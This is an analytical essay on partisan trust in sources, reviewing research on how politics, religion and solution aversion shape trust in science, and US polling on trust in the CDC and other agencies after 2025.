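Philosophers disagree about whether to put more trust in sources that share one's politics, a cue that Goldman and Anderson don't recommend. Regina Rini named this practice "partisan epistemology" in 2017 and defended some of it. Many political claims depend partly on values. If a source shares my values, then by my own standards it tends to get questions about values right, which gives me a reason to trust it on claims where values matter.

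*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), a paper in *Social Epistemology*, develops that defence, starting from two qualities people look for in a source, competence and benevolence. A benevolent source cares about the listener's interests and so is less likely to mislead them.

Shared politics could be a sign that an authority is worth trusting. A voter may want everyone to have affordable medicine but be unable to follow the arguments about how to fund it. An expert who wants the same thing is more likely to recommend a scheme that the voter would approve of if they understood it. People in the same social position may also know things that outsiders miss. For example, a legislator from a working-class town may know how a benefit rule works in practice. Opponents have more reason to mislead on bitterly contested subjects, so it makes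 more sense to be wary of them there.

The defence is strongest for claims that mix facts with values and weakest for purely factual ones, since having the right values about medicine doesn't help anyone read a clinical trial. It also fits poorly with the experiments by Marks and colleagues, in which people preferred help from the politically like-minded even when sorting shapes. The *Social Epistemology* paper suggests that participants may have been guarding against deception, since some people don't take trivial tasks seriously. That is possible, but participants kept turning to like-minded people even when others had been more accurate, and past accuracy is better evidence of who will help than politics is.

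The paper fairly presents other objections from three philosophers. Worsnip points out that people on one's own side can also exploit one's trust, perhaps more easily than opponents can. Woodard doubts that people choose their party because it shares their values, since they may have taken their values from the party. In one study, when people's party and their position on an issue no longer matched, they changed their position in 53% of cases and their party in only 28%. If people got their values from their party, sharing those values is no sign that the party is right.

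The third objection, from Millar (2023) in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, concerns public statements. An industrialist who lied in a speech to mislead environmentalists would also mislead their own supporters, and would lose credibility with them when the truth came out. Listeners on the other side therefore have less reason to fear lies in public than in private. This seems too generous to public figures, who sometimes mislead their supporters with few consequences.

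Relying on like-minded people is generally a sensible way to reach accurate beliefs, and Millar thinks we should assume that people want accuracy unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Millar therefore doesn't accept the usual criticisms that partisans are gullible, lazy or uninterested in the truth. Their mistake is to give shared politics too much weight and overlook better sources that are easy to find.

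Millar describes an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman and colleagues in which people gave too much weight to their party's position. Participants read a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak argument on the other. Without party labels, they moved towards the side with the strong argument. When they learned that members of Congress from their own party supported the side with the weak argument, and that the other party opposed it, they moved towards that side instead.

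Party loyalty may matter less when people know more about a policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. This fits Millar's account of people who want the right answer but rely too heavily on the most readily available evidence. It also suggests a forum would do more good by posting the details of a proposal than by urging members to think for themselves.

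### Can a biased prior excuse anything?

The argument so far takes people's starting beliefs for granted, and critics of the Bayesian defence object to this. Bayes' rule specifies how people should change their beliefs, but not which beliefs they should start with. Someone who became 90% sure of a claim through wishful thinking could apply the rule correctly and dismiss every expert who disagreed. Their conclusion would still rest on wishful thinking, even though they had updated their beliefs rationally.

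Beliefs about sources make it easier for people to hold the opinions they want to hold. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, by the political scientist Andrew Little, models people who want to reach a certain conclusion but also need it to be plausible. Someone who wants to think well of a politician has to explain the bad press, and can do so by deciding that the newspapers are biased. They might then give the newspapers' bias as the reason for their opinion, when they came to believe in it because they wanted to think well of the politician.

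Thaler's experiment offers some evidence that what looks like an honest prior can partly be old motivated reasoning. The true messages corrected people's mistaken guesses, and the false ones reinforced them. People trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones on political topics, but not on neutral topics. Some of this was because false messages more often suited their party, but a gap of about 3 points remained after allowing for that. Thaler's explanation is that people's existing errors partly reflect what they wanted to believe in the past.

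The usual reply is that enough evidence should outweigh a prior, wherever it came from. If several experts of the same kind independently deny the claim that the reader in the earlier example is 90% sure of, the reader should be 79% sure after one denial, 62% after two, 41% after three and 23% after four. The prior therefore doesn't justify still being 90% sure after four denials. The reader should also raise the estimated chance that the first expert is competent, which had dropped to 26%, back up to about 53%.

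Readers can also protect themselves by deciding how much weight a source deserves before they learn what it found. Someone who judges a police study this way can't mark it down for an unwelcome result. The benchmark ratings in *Of preferences and priors* came from people who had not yet learned the results.

This reply works only if the experts are independent. Four spokespeople for one agency count as roughly one source, and so do four scientists relying on the same flawed dataset. A forum member who thinks the experts are copying each other, or lying together, can therefore reasonably keep disagreeing for much longer. But that is a factual claim, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that the experts all disagree with the member.

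## Why do some scientific findings meet distrust when most do not?

People can doubt experts because of what they want to be true or what they already believe, but neither explains why they doubt them mostly on a few subjects. To find out what sets the contested subjects apart, researchers have to compare many subjects, but much of the work has concentrated on climate change, evolution and vaccines.

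In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) wrote 17 statements for a broader comparison. They first checked with a separate group of Americans that people expected each topic to divide the public politically. Twelve statements concerned global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, the heritability of IQ, the accuracy of stereotypes, homeopathy, acupuncture, essential oils and detox treatments. The other five concerned sex and gender, including the pay gap and the effect of testosterone on athletes.

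Two samples of Americans, with 691 and 1,018 people, said how much they agreed with each statement. The table shows the correlation between giving the scientific answer and three characteristics of the respondents, for seven of the topics. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Negative numbers in the party column mean that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to give the scientific answer. Each cell gives the correlations for both samples.

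| Topic | Republican rather than Democrat | More religious | Knows more basic science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.45, −0.27 | −0.13, −0.01 | 0.05, 0.15 |
| Evolution | −0.28, −0.16 | −0.45, −0.29 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| Big Bang | −0.25, −0.12 | −0.41, −0.23 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| Vaccine safety | −0.12, −0.18 | −0.19, −0.23 | 0.21, 0.25 |
| Nuclear power | 0.09, 0.16 | −0.04, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.09 |
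| GM food safety | 0.03, −0.01 | −0.22, −0.25 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Detox treatments | −0.01, −0.05 | −0.23, −0.33 | 0.23, 0.21 |

Only answers about global warming and about whether sex is always clearly male or female correlated with politics above 0.2 in both samples. On some topics, including the pay gap and nuclear power, Republicans were more likely to give the answer the researchers scored as scientific. Party made almost no difference on GM food and detox treatments.

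People still disagreed a great deal about most of the statements, and many rejected the scientific position, but they didn't divide by party. We can therefore infer very little about how a forum member votes from their doubts about the safety of GM food.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nearly half of the second sample failed an attention check, though the correlations were similar among those who passed. The researchers also didn't measure how closely people followed politics, and those who follow it closely may divide more sharply. Agreeing with a statement isn't quite the same as trusting the scientists behind it.

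### Reasoning ability and the exceptions

Pennycook and colleagues also tested the more disputed part of Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, that better reasoners are more biased. If the theory is right, better reasoners in the two parties should move in opposite directions on contested topics. The researchers combined three measures: a test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and the ability to see through random sentences that sound profound.

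In the first sample, better reasoners in the two parties did not diverge significantly on any of the 17 topics, but in the second they diverged on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. On vaccines, better reasoners were more likely to accept the science in both parties and both samples. Across all 68 combinations of topic, party and sample, better reasoners were more likely to accept the scientific answer in 40 and less likely in six, with no clear difference in the rest.

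Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments that examined global warming more closely. Participants rated six arguments, three on each side, and some were told to view them "through a political lens". If the theory was right, the researchers expected this instruction to widen the gap between the parties, especially among good reasoners. In the second experiment, with 911 people, the model's estimates for the worst and best scorers on the reasoning test were as follows.

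| Reasoning score | Extra agreement with one's own side's arguments, no instruction | With the political instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 6 points out of 100 | 16 points |
| Highest possible | 38 points | 21 points |

Without the instruction, good reasoners were much more partisan than poor reasoners, as the theory predicts. With it, good reasoners became less partisan and poor reasoners became more partisan, which the theory doesn't predict. Perhaps the instruction made good reasoners notice a bias and correct for it. They may also have had stronger prior beliefs about the climate, in which case their partisanship without the instruction needn't have come from protecting a group. Either way, global warming looks like an exception, and conclusions from it don't apply to science in general.

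### Findings with unwelcome remedies

A finding may be unwelcome because people dislike what they expect a government to do about it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this solution aversion in a 2014 paper. In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of rising temperatures after reading about a free-market remedy than after reading about government regulation. Liberals could also show solution aversion. People who favoured gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

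A forecast of global warming can be correct even if the proposed remedy is a bad idea, but readers might take the remedy as a clue to the writer's politics. A Republican who sees a call for regulation might infer that the writer is a political opponent and trust the forecast less for that reason. This is closer to judging a source than to wishful thinking.

Solution aversion explains some of the contrasts among the 17 topics quite well. Accepting that emissions are heating the planet might lead to new taxes and limits on people's freedom, while accepting that detox treatments don't work would lead to neither. Solution aversion explains distrust of evolution poorly, since hardly any policy follows from evolution outside the school curriculum.

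It also fits the dispute about encryption. A forum member who hates the idea of police reading private messages has a motive to doubt that encryption hampers investigations at all. They could instead accept that it does and still think that giving police access would be worse.

### Research that supports regulation

People may also distrust whole fields because of the side those fields tend to help. McCright, Dentzman and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of political ideology on trust in science*, argued that it is too simple to say conservatives distrust science. They separated impact science, which studies the harm that industry does to health and the environment, from production science, which develops new products and technologies. In their American survey, conservatives trusted impact scientists modestly less than liberals did and production scientists slightly more.

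McCright and colleagues connect this to the "anti-reflexivity thesis", which holds that conservatives defend the industrial economy against evidence of its side effects. The idea resembles solution aversion, but here the distrust is a response to the scientist's job. It implies that a conservative would be wary of an environmental scientist before hearing any finding or remedy.

*Reasoning Partisans*, a preprint on public trust across Europe, reports a similar pattern, with left-leaning people trusting impact science more and right-leaning people favouring production science. Education and closeness to a political party both widened the division over impact science, and closeness to a party seemed to matter more. An earlier version, *Motivated Reasoning and Partisanship*, treats the effect of education as a sign of motivated reasoning. This seems to conflict with Pennycook's results, but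 education isn't the same as reasoning ability. Educated people may just be more aware of which findings their side dislikes.

### Distrust of a field or of science as a whole?

Someone who doubts climate scientists may doubt all scientists or only those in that field. In *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, Rekker (2025) tried to separate the two using a survey of 5,306 people in ten European countries. Respondents rated their trust in political and legal institutions, science generally, six scientific fields and six claims. The table shows the link between being right-wing and trusting each field, before and after allowing for trust in institutions and in science as a whole, populist voting and personal characteristics. Negative numbers mean that people further to the right trust the field less.

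| Field | Simple link | After allowing for general trust |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| Sociology | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Agricultural science | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Economics | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Medical science | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Physics | −0.04 | 0.02 |

In the simple comparison, the right distrusts two fields and the left distrusts none. After the adjustment, each side has relatively low trust in two fields. Rekker concludes that left and right are about equally prone to discount science that challenges their outlook, but that the left trusts science more in general.

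The adjusted figures mean that left-wing people trust agricultural scientists less than one would expect given their high trust in science, not that they trust them less than right-wing people do. Whether that counts as selective distrust depends on whether their general trust is the right baseline. All of these effects are small, and because everyone answered at roughly the same time, the survey can't show whether doubts about science in general spread to climate science or the other way round.

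By contrast, the distrust of science among people who vote for populist parties came mostly from distrust of parliaments, courts and other institutions, and little of it was specific to particular fields. This makes it hard to call their distrust selective.

American surveys find more general distrust among conservatives than McCright and colleagues did. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens asked 7,800 Americans about 35 scientific occupations for *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025). Liberals trusted all 35 more than conservatives did, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025). The gap was widest for climate scientists, medical researchers and social scientists, and narrower in technical fields such as industrial chemistry. The subject affected the size of the gap but not its direction.

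In a 2022 pilot survey of 2,780 Americans, which the researchers describe in the supplement to the main study, conservatives trusted economists and computer scientists more than liberals did. In the main study, liberals trusted economists more than conservatives did, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*. The pilot used volunteers from an online panel who each rated six of 45 occupations, so the reversal could reflect the sample or a real change over time.

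The researchers then tried to raise conservatives' trust with five short texts, but none of them worked. One said that scientists protect the order and stability of communities, and another that they create jobs and promote innovation. The others pointed to conservative trust in scientists, to respected figures such as Henry Kissinger who had relied on scientists, and to the roughly 400,000 conservative scientists in the United States.

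The texts are a poor test of solution aversion. They praised scientists in general without changing the implications of any finding, and a paragraph is a weak treatment for an attitude formed over years. If a clash of values causes the distrust, a text that removed the clash should have helped a little.

Trust among conservatives is also low only in comparison with trust among liberals. In *Public Trust in Scientists for Cancer Information Across Political Ideologies* (2025), by Wheldon, Tallapragada and Thompson, 86% of 6,260 American adults had high trust in scientists for information about cancer. The estimated share ranged from 93.7% among liberals to 70.5% among people who called themselves very conservative.

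The liberal figure may not be the correct one either. *Does Partisanship Shape Attitudes toward Science and Public Policy?* reports a 2013 survey of 2,000 Americans in which Republicans were not notably sceptical of scientific advice, while Democrats were particularly receptive to it. A 2026 article, *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that liberals have gained trust for political reasons, much as conservatives have lost it, so neither side's trust matches how trustworthy science is. That is possible, but a rating of trust has no right answer to check it against. Testing the claim would require comparing people's trust in each field with how often its findings hold up.

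The link between politics and trust also depends on the country. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, people who called themselves conservative trusted scientists slightly less overall, but people who placed themselves on the right trusted them very slightly more. The negative link appears mainly in Europe and North America.

### Trust in economists

In economics, the sceptics are more often on the left. Economic findings bear directly on taxes, trade and wages, so almost any of them can imply an unwelcome policy.

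In Gligorić and colleagues' 2022 survey about 45 kinds of scientist, Americans trusted economists and political scientists least, according to Lab Manager's *How much trust do people have in different types of scientists*. In an experiment published in 2023 as *Public perception of scientists*, respondents rated natural scientists 3 to 11 percentage points more trustworthy than economists. They also trusted scientists who belonged to a political party less than independent ones. Party affected ratings of competence less than ratings of trustworthiness, while the scientist's field affected them more.

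In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), the economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the public's views on economic policy with those of experts. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was largest on the questions where economists agreed most, and telling people what the experts thought did little to close it. Differences in politics and personal circumstances explained only part of the gap. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that ordinary people doubted the unstated assumptions behind the economists' answers.

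An economist may say that a trade deal makes a country richer, assuming that the winners could compensate the losers. A factory worker who doesn't expect any compensation can reasonably reject the advice without rejecting the economics. Partisan loyalty explains little here, since the public as a whole disagrees with economists.

Distrust can also be correct. One of the six claims in Rekker's survey was that raising taxes on the rich will reduce government revenue because the rich will work less. Left-wing respondents trusted it less than right-wing ones did, and this was the strongest link between ideology and any of the claims (0.16 after the adjustments). The survey attributed the claim to scientists, but most economists would dispute it as worded, because they think higher taxes reduce revenue only above a certain level. The left-wing doubters therefore agreed with most economists, whatever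 their motives.

People may also judge economists by their presumed politics. In *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, Altenmüller and colleagues (2024) propose that people across the political spectrum trust scientists more when they assume those scientists share their ideology. If so, a left-wing voter could be wary of economists, and a right-wing voter of sociologists, without knowing any of their findings. This would explain why people distrust a whole profession, including members who work on uncontroversial topics. It doesn't explain why the public as a whole has relatively little trust in economists, unless most people assume that economists disagree with them.

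### Religion, morality and habit

Evolution and the Big Bang are the clearest cases in which distrust is linked to a commitment other than politics. In both of Pennycook's samples, rejecting them was more strongly associated with religious belief than with party. Because religious Americans are more likely to be conservative, a survey that compared Republicans and Democrats without asking about religion could easily make some of this link look like partisanship.

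In *Not All Skepticism Is Equal* (2018), Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues found that political conservatism best predicted doubts about climate change, while religious belief and concern for moral purity best predicted doubts about vaccines. Neither religion nor politics accounted for doubts about GM food, which were more common among people who knew less science. Pennycook's table matches this result for politics but not for religion, since religious people in both samples were less likely to accept that GM food is safe.

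The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding call such commitments "attitude roots". In their 2017 model, a stated opinion about a finding stems from something deeper, such as a fear, an ideology, a vested interest or a wish to belong. They argue that disputing the opinion itself therefore achieves little, and recommend appealing to the root instead. The failure of the five texts for conservatives suggests that this is hard to do.

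Moral objections often concern nature. *Why are people antiscience, and what can we do about it?* (Philipp-Muller, Lee and Petty, 2022), a review of the psychology of rejecting science, cites evidence that people who value naturalness and purity tend to resist vaccines and GM food because both seem to tamper with nature. Distrust need not be political. Smokers find it easier to doubt the evidence on lung disease than to give up smoking, and keen video gamers are more likely to reject evidence that games do harm.

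Trust in scientists also depends on whether people see them as moral. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, found that perceived competence and perceived morality were the best predictors of trust. Competence mattered about equally for every type of scientist, but the importance of morality varied. This helps explain how someone can think a group of scientists is very competent and still refuse to believe them.

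### How separate are these explanations?

Philipp-Muller and colleagues sort the reasons for rejecting science into four groups, which they call bases:

1. The source seems incompetent, dishonest or biased.
2. The listener belongs to a group that is hostile to the science.
3. The message contradicts what the listener believes, likes or thinks right.
4. The style of the message doesn't suit the way the listener thinks, for example because it is full of uncertainty and the listener wants a definite answer.

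Solution aversion belongs mainly to the third group, since the listener dislikes what the message implies. Distrust of regulatory science starts in the first group, as a judgement about a type of scientist, but people make that judgement because the findings are unwelcome. Religious objections to evolution fall into all of the first three groups. Evolution contradicts a belief, a congregation may reject it together, and many religious people think scientists are atheists and so biased against them.

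The mechanisms therefore overlap heavily, and counting them as independent causes would exaggerate how much researchers understand. A conservative who doubts a climate scientist might dislike carbon taxes, distrust the profession, go along with friends or assume that the scientist is a liberal. All four would produce the same answer in a survey. Experiments that change one thing at a time, as Campbell and Kay did with the remedy, can show that a mechanism can cause distrust, but not how much distrust it causes outside the laboratory.

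The fourth group of explanations, thinking styles, better explains why some people are sceptical about everything than why others distrust only some findings. A person who wants definite answers wants them on every subject, so that preference can't easily explain why they accept physics and reject climate science, unless scientists present climate findings less definitely.

Politics is powerful, according to Philipp-Muller and colleagues, because it affects whom people find credible, which groups they belong to, what they value and perhaps how they like to receive information. That would explain global warming, where the proposed remedies, the field and people's loyalties all divide them along the same political lines. Few other findings meet all of those conditions, which is probably why most of the 17 topics divided the parties so little.

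Researchers disagree about whether knowing more science makes people more likely to accept scientific findings. Philipp-Muller and colleagues say that teaching people general scientific facts doesn't, because well-informed people are better at defending what they already think. Pennycook and colleagues found that basic knowledge was the most consistent predictor of accepting science across the 17 topics, and was never associated with rejecting it. But knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms may be a sign of a good education, or of liking science, rather than a cause of believing that vaccines are safe.

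The two sides disagree less about teaching people the science of a particular subject. Pennycook and colleagues cite experiments in which learning how genetic modification works made people more positive about GM food, and others in which learning the science behind climate change made people more likely to accept it.

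## How does trust in an institution change when another party runs it?

Unlike economists and climate scientists, government agencies get new leaders after an election. Most of the recent evidence on how this affects trust comes from the United States. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, in charge of the Department of Health and Human Services. That department oversees the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recommends vaccines for Americans.

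*One Year In* (2026), a national poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found the largest change. The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% in spring 2025 to 34% in spring 2026. Over the same period, it fell from 77% to 47% among independents and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%. The share of all adults who trusted the recommendations "a great deal" fell from 38% to 12%.

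KFF (2026), a nonprofit organisation that researches health policy, found a smaller fall. It asks people whether they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. The share of Democrats who did fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026. Republican trust rose from 40% in 2023 to 51% in April 2025, then fell to 43% in January 2026.

Trust in the CDC is 33 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in Harvard's poll, but 12 points higher among Democrats in KFF's.

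### Why the polls disagree about the CDC

Other polls from 2026 divide in the same way. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the CDC trustworthy. But in the Gallup poll reported in Adkins's *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (2026), Republicans rated the agency's job performance higher than Democrats did. KFF asked again in the summer, this time about health information in general, and found little change since January.

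| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about the CDC | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January | Trust it for reliable vaccine information | 55% | 43% |
| YouGov, February | Rate it trustworthy | 51% | 33% |
| Harvard, March–April | Trust its health recommendations | 34% | 67% |
| KFF, summer | Trust it for reliable health information | 58% | 49% |
| Gallup, September | Rate its work excellent or good | 20% | 32% |

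The wording of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Harvard asked about recommendations, which Kennedy and his appointees can change. Gallup asked about performance, which invites people to judge whoever is in charge. KFF asked about information. A Democrat could believe that the CDC's staff still count measles cases accurately but that its new vaccine advice is bad. That person would trust the CDC more as an epistemic authority than as a governing one, and would give KFF and Harvard different answers without contradicting themselves.

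Other differences between the polls explain less. Harvard counted people who trusted the CDC "somewhat", while KFF counted those with a "fair amount" of trust, which may be harder to agree to. That could be why both parties looked more trusting in Harvard's poll than in KFF's in spring 2025, but it can't explain why Democrats looked much less trusting in Harvard's poll a year later. The dates can't explain that either, since KFF found no further fall after January.

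The polls also sort people differently. Harvard counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, according to the school's summary, *Poll* (2026), while KFF seems to count them as independents. Leaners are usually less loyal than members, so including them should have made Harvard's party gap smaller. A pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to settle the matter.

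The polls agree that Democrats trust the CDC far less than they used to. In Gallup's polling, the share of Democrats who rated its work positively fell from 65% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. Republicans' trust has recovered less, and the size of the recovery depends on the question. Gallup found a rise from 19% in 2024 to 32% in 2026, but only about 600 people answered the CDC question in 2026, so each party's figure is based on roughly 300 people or fewer.

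### Which agencies changed sides

The Pew Research Center asked about many agencies at once, so its surveys can be used to check whether the CDC is unusual. *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats' Views Shift More* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) compares Pew's surveys from 2024 and August 2025. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with a favourable view of each agency.

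| Agency | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 41% | 68% | 57% | 26% |
| Department of Justice | 33% | 51% | 55% | 28% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 33% | 51% | 68% | 47% |
| CDC | 33% | 40% | 78% | 69% |

National figures show little of this change. The share of all Americans with a favourable view of the Justice Department fell only from 43% to 39%, because nearly as many Republicans came to like it as Democrats stopped liking it.

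The same president was in charge of the National Weather Service, which 75% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats viewed favourably. For the National Park Service, the figures were 78% and 79%. YouGov found a similar contrast in February 2026 when it measured net trust, the share of people who called an agency trustworthy minus the share who called it untrustworthy. The Park Service scored 57 among Republicans and 53 among Democrats, while the Drug Enforcement Administration scored 43 and −12.

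A new president doesn't automatically split opinion about an agency. The agencies that divide opinion mostly enforce laws or give advice that the parties argue about. Weather forecasts are also easy to check, because people find out the next day whether it rained, but few people can check whether the Justice Department has brought a prosecution for political reasons.

Opinion of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, also changed little. About 60% of Democrats viewed it favourably in both years, and Republicans moved only from 35% to 41%. Trump had not taken control of the bank when Pew ran the 2025 survey, so people may have been responding to who ran each institution rather than just to who was president. But the bank's work hadn't changed much either, so its case can't show whether leadership or policy matters more.

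Pew repeated the survey in autumn 2026. Views of the Justice Department were almost the same as a year earlier, at 40% favourable and 45% unfavourable (Atske, 2026, *How Americans View Federal Agencies*). Views of Homeland Security were 43% favourable and 42% unfavourable. The Weather Service was still popular across the political spectrum, with 72% of Americans viewing it favourably.

Some Republican enthusiasm for the federal government has faded. The share of Republicans who viewed Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, favourably fell from 72% to two-thirds in the year to autumn 2026, according to Cerda (2026) in *Americans' Views of ICE Grow More Negative*. Gallup's ratings of the Defense, State and Justice Departments reached new lows in 2026, Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*. Republicans account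 for part of the general decline, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds*. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the share of Republicans who thought the government was working worse than a year before rose from 17% to 28%, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government.

### Are people following their party?

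People might trust whatever their own party runs, or they might be reacting to what an agency does under its new leaders. In the first case, trust should jump soon after the change of president and then settle, while in the second it should change when the agency's decisions change.

KFF polls often enough that its results can be compared with events. The figures below come from its April 2025 poll and January 2026 report, except the September 2025 results, which come from Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

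| KFF poll | Democrats who trust the CDC on vaccines | Republicans who do | What had changed since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | 40% | – |
| April 2025 | 70% | 51% | Trump had taken office and Kennedy ran the health department |
| September 2025 | 64% | 39% | Kennedy had replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | The CDC had cut its childhood vaccine schedule |

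By April 2025, trust had fallen 18 points among Democrats and risen 11 among Republicans. Kennedy didn't remove all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee until June, TechTarget reports, and the childhood vaccine schedule changed later. The timing therefore supports the idea that people's trust depends on which party is in charge. However, Democrats knew Kennedy's views on vaccines, so some may have lost trust because they expected bad advice.

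Past changes of president support the same explanation. In Pew's telephone surveys up to 2020, members of each party tended to like the Justice Department and Homeland Security more when their own party held the presidency, though the gaps were smaller then. Partisans' views of government surveillance have shifted in much the same way. Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025) notes that the changes in Gallup's ratings resembled those of Trump's first term and the start of Joe Biden's presidency.

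In the Harvard poll, 94% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats supported the advice in the government's new dietary guidelines to limit sugar and highly processed food, and large majorities of both supported eating more protein. But 83% of Republicans and only 37% of Democrats supported the changes to the food pyramid as a whole. Many Democrats apparently liked the main advice and disliked the package with the administration's name on it. Part of the package was divisive on its own, though, since 80% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats supported eating more beef and whole milk.

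### Or are they reacting to new advice?

Party control can't explain why Democrats trusted the CDC in Trump's first term. KFF's polling dashboard (2026) shows high trust in both parties at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, when KFF found that 85% of all Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the agency. In January 2026, with Trump back in office, fewer than half of Americans trusted it on vaccines. If only the party in charge mattered, Republican trust should also have returned to its old level. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work positively fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and had recovered only to 32% by 2026. The pandemic seems to have damaged trust in a way that a Republican president couldn't repair.

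The fall in trust among independents is also evidence against party loyalty as the explanation. The independents in Harvard's survey don't lean to either party, yet their trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 30 points in a year.

Democrats' trust also kept falling after the change of president, including by nine points between September 2025 and January 2026. During that time, the CDC reduced the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 to 11, which Kennedy had predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". Among the half of adults who had heard about the change, 53% told KFF it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. In this group, 80% of Democrats said it lowered their trust, while about half of Republicans said it made no difference.

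However, asking people why they changed their minds is a weak test. A Democrat who had already stopped trusting the CDC in April 2025 might still blame the vaccine schedule, because that is a more respectable reason than disliking the president.

Republican trust is the hardest pattern for the party explanation to account for. It rose to 51% in April 2025 and then fell to 39% by September, with a Republican president in office throughout. KFF's margin of error for each party was 6 points in January 2026. If it was similar in these polls, a fall of 12 points is unlikely to be chance. The new vaccine schedule can't have caused the fall, because the CDC announced the major changes afterwards. KFF ran the September poll at about the time Trump and Kennedy warned pregnant women against the painkiller Tylenol because of a supposed link to autism, and that warning may have reduced some Republicans'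 trust.

Another possibility is that Republicans were following their leaders' view of the agency. Kennedy has questioned the influence of drug companies on the health agencies he now runs, and someone who believes him has a reason to distrust the CDC even while he oversees it. In April 2025, 73% of Republicans trusted Kennedy on vaccines and only 51% trusted the CDC, so some trusted him but not the agency.

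Neither explanation easily covers state and local health departments, which the president doesn't run. In Harvard's polls, trust in their recommendations fell from 80% to 66% for state departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones. People may have judged public health in general by what they heard about the CDC, or become unsure whom to believe when official bodies gave conflicting advice.

The polls also generally question different people each time, so some of the change could be a composition effect. For example, a Republican who dislikes the new vaccine policy might start calling themselves an independent, which would make the remaining Republicans look more trusting. Some people may also rate an agency badly to criticise the president rather than because they distrust the agency, which is known as expressive responding.

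My best reading of the timing would be that both processes happened.

The change of president seems to have changed trust in the agency among both parties at first. The agency lost more trust among Democrats, independents and possibly some Republicans because of its later decisions.

### When a change of mind is reasonable

Someone who trusted the CDC in 2023 and doubts it in 2026 may have applied the same standard both times, because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since replaced the agency's vaccine advisers and changed its recommendations. If the earlier advisers were better qualified, a careful person should trust the new advice less. By the same reasoning, a Republican who thought the agency's previous leaders let politics influence their advice could trust the new advice more. These two people can't both be right about the previous leaders, but both may be judging consistently.

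Members of both parties share some doubts. In KFF's January poll, only 44% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had at least some confidence that federal health agencies base decisions on science rather than officials' personal views.

A double standard would mean judging the same advice differently depending on who was president. Researchers could test for this by showing people the same recommendation and evidence and varying only the administration that issued it. These polls can't test for it because the advice and the administration changed together.

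A forum member who linked to the CDC's vaccine pages in 2021 and tells people to ignore them in 2026 may be responding to a change in what the pages say, rather than abandoning science for politics. A critic would need to compare the two versions and the evidence for each. These surveys describe American adults in general, so they don't show how many forum members make that comparison.

### Party cues in experiments

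Experiments can separate the influence of a party from that of a policy's content by varying the party cue, which is the information people get about where a party or its leaders stand.

For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a description of a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. When they didn't know the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When they did, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered, even if that meant liberals supporting strict welfare or conservatives supporting generous welfare.

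The students said that their party's position hadn't influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents. In the last of the four studies, the party's position changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy and its moral meaning, so they may have sincerely believed they were judging the policy itself. People can't always say how much their party has affected them, which is a reason for caution about KFF's finding that 80% of Democrats who knew of the new vaccine schedule said it had reduced their trust.

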